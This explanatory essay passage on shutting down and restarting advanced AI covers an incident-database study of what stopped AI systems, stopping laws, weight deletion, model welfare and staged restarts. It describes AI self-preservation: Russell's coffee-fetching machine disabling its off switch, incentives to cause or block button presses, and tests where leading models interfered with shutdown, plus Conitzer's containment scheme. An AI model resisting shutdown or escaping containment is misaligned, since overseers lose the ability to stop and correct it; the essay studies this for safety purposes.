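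In an emergency the engineers should reverse much of this order, cutting access immediately and repairing the damage later. Suppose an abrupt stop would kill ten people because hospitals use the system, while an orderly stop would take 24 hours longer. If each extra hour carries a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe that kills a million people, the orderly stop causes 24 deaths on average, so the abrupt one is better. The company will not know the hourly risk this precisely, but it can decide beforehand which warning signs justify skipping the careful steps.

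If the developer has published the weights, it can't fully switch the system off. Websites that host the weights can remove them, which slows their spread, but copies that people have already saved will work as well as the original.

### What stopped AI systems in 1,213 incidents

Perez tested these ideas on the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses involving AI. The May 2026 edition contained 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 of them to develop rules for classifying incidents and applied the rules to the other 1,400. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately read the reports on each incident and recorded what had stopped the system or what could have. Perez resolved their disagreements with rules fixed in advance and decided the hard cases personally. Perez also excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

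Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these cases, or 80%. Institutions stopped most of the other 241. Companies withdrew their own products in 76 cases, government bodies ordered 58 stops, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34 systems. A technical cutoff inside the system, the closest equivalent to a kill switch, was used in only 32 cases.

Of the 972 unstopped systems, Perez judged that someone could have stopped 340 with means already available. Stopping the other 632 was possible in principle, but either legal authority (506 cases) or technology (126) was missing. But for AI agents, the systems in the database most like an AGI, technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. Giving an official the power to stop such an agent would achieve little without the technology to do it.

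The 80% figure doesn't measure how likely a company is to fail to stop a dangerous AGI. A catalogue of harms contains few cases in which somebody acted in time, because such cases rarely make the news. Perez also counted an incident as unstopped if the system was withdrawn only after the harm was complete, as when a Californian shopping mall took its security robots off patrol within days of one hitting a small child in 2016.

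The coding is uncertain too. The two models agreed in 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which the models agreed, chosen mostly because they were difficult or serious, and changed the coding of five. One coding rule treated deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap, which raises the legal share considerably. The finding about agents rests on few cases and on the least reliable classification. It is still the more useful finding for AGI, because it fits what engineers know about how hard it is to stop software that acts in many places.

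### Laws on stopping

Seven of Perez's forty instruments contain binding requirements on stopping: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese regulations, two Korean laws and one Vietnamese law. Most of them concern a service or its use. California's act, for example, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the labels that identify AI-generated content, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

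Three of the seven cover systems already in operation. The EU requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure, but gives no public authority the power to use it. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, but there is no dedicated organisation to carry it out. Vietnam divides responsibility most clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the authorities can also order a suspension.

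Governments elsewhere may still have some power to act, because Perez's count leaves out laws on particular activities, such as driving, and general powers like the export controls that took Fable 5 offline. But no instrument in the survey covers the servers, chips or electricity that a running agent needs. By Perez's reading, the current safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also have no provision for halting a model that is already running.

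Perez proposes that everyone who controls part of an AI system should have to maintain a way to stop that part, under a plan agreed before the system goes into use. In an emergency, an agency could order cloud companies and similar firms to interrupt a specified activity. The agency would give its reasons and state the conditions for restarting, and each order would expire after a short time unless the agency renewed it. Some researchers would go further and build chips that stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator regularly renews their authorisation. This would make stopping the default, but it would also give whoever renews the authorisation great power over everyone who uses the chips.

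### When people depend on the system

A shutdown becomes harder as people come to rely on the system, even if the engineering stays the same. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours after many paying customers asked for the model back. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of them wanted more time to move their work to the new model, and some preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) adds that people had become attached to a model known for trying to please them.

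OpenAI spent the next six months giving its newer models more personality and letting users adjust their tone. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Other companies' software could still use the model through OpenAI's programming interface. Organisations that rely on older models can also keep some of them for a limited period, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

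This was an easy case because OpenAI had a more capable replacement, faced no emergency, and could take six months. A developer that switched off an AGI because it was dangerous would have to offer its customers something weaker, perhaps within hours. The customers who changed OpenAI's mind had lost only a chatbot they liked. Hospitals, banks and government departments would have stronger reasons to object and more influence over the decision.

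Switching off an AGI also becomes more disruptive the longer it has been in use, because organisations dismiss the staff who used to do the work and the remaining staff get out of practice. A developer could slow this by requiring customers that run essential services to work without the AGI for one planned day every few months. A hospital that could not manage for a day would find out while the system was still available.

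### Building a system that accepts shutdown

Everything described so far is harder if the AGI resists being switched off. Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The machine can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so a sufficiently intelligent one has a reason to disable the switch, even with no fear of death. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal.

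A penalty for disobeying a stop command won't deter a system that gains more by finishing its task. If it loses 1,000 points for disobeying and earns 5,000 for finishing, it will disobey. Perez cites a proof that no ordinary scale of rewards can make disobedience always unacceptable, because the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward. The designer must instead rank obeying a stop command above every other goal. If the system is rewarded for being switched off, it may try to get someone to press the button. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved that agents meeting some modest-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, even if they have to give something up to do so. More patient agents, which are more useful for long projects, can have a stronger incentive to do this.

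Russell's solution is to keep the system uncertain about what people want. Suppose it is considering an action equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to its owner. Acting without asking is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it lets a well-informed owner decide, the owner will allow the good action and stop the bad one, for an average of 5. The system therefore does better if it leaves the owner able to switch it off. But if the owner makes the wrong choice 40% of the time, deferring is worth only 1.8, and the system does better by ignoring the owner. A system that is certain its action is good also gains nothing from asking. An AGI that understood most subjects better than its owner might often be in one of these two situations.

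Conitzer considers giving an AI the main goal of being shut down and the secondary goal of doing useful work. The developer would run it inside two layers of containment, with an off switch between them. The inner layer would be deliberately weak, so that any dangerous ability would let the AI reach the switch. The switch might be a public web page that shuts the AI down when it visits. An AI too weak to escape the inner layer would do its work instead, while one that gained unrestricted internet access would immediately use it to shut itself down.

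Conitzer lists many ways this could go wrong. The AI might shut itself down in a destructive way, or first help other AIs shut down. Training might not instil the intended goal. The developers might overlook a dangerous ability that provides no way out. If the system shut itself down, its owners might strengthen the inner layer and restart it, which would defeat the purpose. The idea works best as an extra safeguard on top of others, which is how Conitzer presents it.

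In controlled tests, leading models from several companies have sometimes interfered with attempts to shut them down, although only two of Perez's 1,213 real incidents involved a system that resisted. Since nobody can yet guarantee that an AGI will cooperate, a developer should rely on controls that the system cannot change, such as credentials held by someone else, and treat its willingness to stop as an extra safeguard.

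### Keeping the weights or destroying them

After a shutdown, the developer has to decide whether to keep or delete the weights. In *On model weight preservation*, Haggstrom argues that keeping them would be reckless if the danger is severe enough. He imagines a company that discovers, months after releasing a model, that it is extremely dangerous in biology, hacking or self-improvement. As long as the weights exist, an outsider might steal them, or the model or a related one might copy them out of the company.

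Deletion also destroys evidence. Researchers could no longer run the model to find out why it misbehaved or test whether a proposed repair would have worked. Investigators could not check the developer's account of an accident, so a developer that had caused one might want to delete the model. Everyone would also lose whatever benefits the system could have brought once made safe.

How much safety deletion adds depends on how soon somebody else could build an equivalent system. Suppose thieves have a 1% chance each year of taking the stored weights. Over ten years, the chance of theft is about 10%. But if other developers will have equally capable systems in three years, a stolen copy adds much less danger after that, so the relevant chance is only about 3%. The developer can also retrain the model if it still has the data, chips and staff. Deletion therefore protects people most when the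 system is far ahead of its rivals and hard to reproduce, which is also when its owner would least want to delete it.

The dispute over whether to destroy the last official stocks of smallpox virus is a useful comparison. The World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, and only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially kept the live virus. In 1996 the organisation's member states recommended destroying these stocks by June 1999, but they repeatedly postponed the date. Supporters of destruction feared an accident or theft. Opponents wanted to use the virus to develop drugs and vaccines, and doubted that destroying the official stocks would eliminate it. Later events supported that doubt. In 2014, staff clearing a storeroom at a government site in Maryland found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s. A few years later, Canadian researchers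 reported that they had built the related horsepox virus from mail-order DNA for about $100,000.

Both discoveries have counterparts in AI. A developer may hold copies of the weights that it has forgotten about, and its rivals may learn to rebuild the system. The weights are even easier to copy than the virus, since a thief can duplicate the files and leave the originals in place. The smallpox case also shows how a temporary decision to keep something dangerous can last for decades if each review ends in another postponement.

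Under Anthropic's May 2025 safety policy, the company would delete a model's weights if the model needed stronger protection against theft and the company could provide neither that protection nor an adequate temporary substitute. Anthropic thought this would rarely be necessary, since it could usually move the weights to an isolated network. It published a comprehensive rewrite of the policy in February 2026, so the 2025 clause is not necessarily a current commitment.

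In November 2025, while that clause was still in force, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every model it releases or uses significantly inside the company for at least as long as the company exists. The announcement makes no exception for a model that proves too dangerous to store. For this reason, Haggstrom thinks Anthropic should not have made the promise. Anthropic should at least add the exception.

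In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo company, to delete face-recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. The commission relied on the company's sworn statement that it had complied, because outsiders can't easily verify that no copy remains.

A reader of Haggstrom's essay suggested storing a dangerous model offline in a high-security building, letting researchers study it there, and setting a date for permanent deletion. This is a better default than keeping the weights indefinitely or destroying them at once. Somebody would have to justify keeping the weights past that date, so the decision couldn't keep being put off, as it was with the smallpox virus.

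The developer could also encrypt the weights and divide the key among five people so that any three can unlock them. If each person independently had a 2% chance per year of losing their part to a thief, the chance of at least three parts being stolen in a given year would be about one in 13,000. But one attack might reach several people at once, so the holders should work for different organisations. Similarly, for AI that can automate research, Anthropic's July 2026 policy recommends internal controls strong enough to restrict even the chief executive. Dividing the key also makes deletion easier. If every copy of the weights is encrypted, destroying any three of the five parts makes all the copies useless, including any that the developer has lost track of.

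### Could a shutdown wrong the system?

Switching off an AGI might harm it if it could have experiences or interests of its own, though people usually ask only whether a shutdown protects humans. Nobody knows how to test for such experiences or interests, and Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake.

Anthropic says it preserves weights because some users value particular models, researchers can still learn from old ones, and a model may behave less dangerously if replacement is not final. It also cites the possible welfare of its models, which it calls the most speculative reason. Anthropic interviews each model before retiring it and records any preferences about future models, without promising to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement but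 asked for more support for users who had become attached to a model. Claude Opus 3, retired in January 2026, was the first to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, rejects this approach. In October 2026 Business Standard reported his view that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. By December, according to TechSpot, he was calling the protection of model welfare "very dangerous", arguing that a model will be very hard to control if it learns in training that its welfare matters.

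The second objection could be right even if the first is wrong. A system that did have interests might still become more dangerous if its makers taught it to defend them. Anthropic predicts nearly the opposite, that a model will resist less if it has less to lose. Researchers could test this by comparing otherwise similar models trained with and without such reassurance, and the result would matter for shutdown whatever they believed about consciousness. Haggstrom takes the possibility of AI welfare seriously but rejects the safety argument for preserving weights. He argues that if people have to choose their policies to avoid provoking an AI, they should not have built it.

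Suspension and deletion may also differ morally. Companies already end millions of model runs every day, whenever a conversation or task finishes. If ending a run wronged the system, ordinary use would be a far larger problem than one shutdown. Suspending a system with its weights and memory saved adds little to this problem, because the system could later continue from where it stopped. Deletion removes that possibility. Still, storing weights that nobody ever runs may do nothing for the system's welfare. *Model weight preservation* treats the direct benefit to models as doubtful, though it considers Anthropic's promise to preserve weights a good precedent.

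Uncertainty about the system's moral status is a modest reason to suspend it rather than delete it, and to save the working memory of running agents when this is easy. It does not justify delaying an emergency stop, because the danger to people would be much better established than the harm to the system, and suspension leaves time to reconsider.

### Turning it back on

Restarting needs its own rules, and Perez found no AI law or policy that specifies who may authorise a restart or on what evidence. Aviation offers a better model. Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes. The American order set no return date, and airlines did not have to wait for the accident investigators to finish. The regulator lifted the order 20 months later, after listing the repairs and changes every aircraft needed before it could fly again.

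A developer should write its conditions for turning an AGI back on before it has to shut the system down, because after a shutdown it will be losing money every day and will want to believe that the fault was small. The conditions should depend on why it shut the system down. If the AGI misbehaved, engineers should have to explain the cause and show that the repair works in situations they did not use to design it. If the fear was theft or misuse, outsiders should test the new security. If society was unprepared, the developer should show that the repairs or laws it was waiting for are in place. In every case, staff should first show that they can carry out the shutdown procedure again within a set time.

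Vague conditions for ending a shutdown can be expensive. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the order as a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", and officials replaced it with another that had the same effect. Drilling rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Companies that depended on an AGI would also need to know what conditions had to be met before it was turned back on.

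The developer can then restore access in stages, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, and require more evidence at each stage. The numbers in the following plan are only examples.

| Stage | Who uses the AGI | Condition for moving to the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated study | A few researchers, on computers with no outside connection | The cause is known, and every shutdown drill succeeds |
| Limited internal work | Selected staff, who may not use it to build a successor | No serious incident in 3,000 monitored tasks |
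| Vetted outsiders | Organisations that have tested a substitute | No serious incident in 30,000 monitored tasks |
| General use | Everyone the developer intended to serve | Approval lapses after a year unless someone renews it |

If the AGI completes 3,000 tasks without a serious incident, the true rate of such incidents is probably below 0.1% of tasks. After 30,000, it is probably below 0.01%. Both estimates assume that the AGI behaves in these tasks as it would in general use. A serious incident at any stage should automatically return the system to isolated study, without a meeting to decide whether the incident was serious enough.

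No matter who ordered the shutdown, one named person should have to approve each stage in writing. That person should have the same independence from management that Rosenbacke and colleagues want for the person who can stop a release. If the approver refuses, the AGI stays off until the next review, when the company must also justify keeping the AGI's weights.
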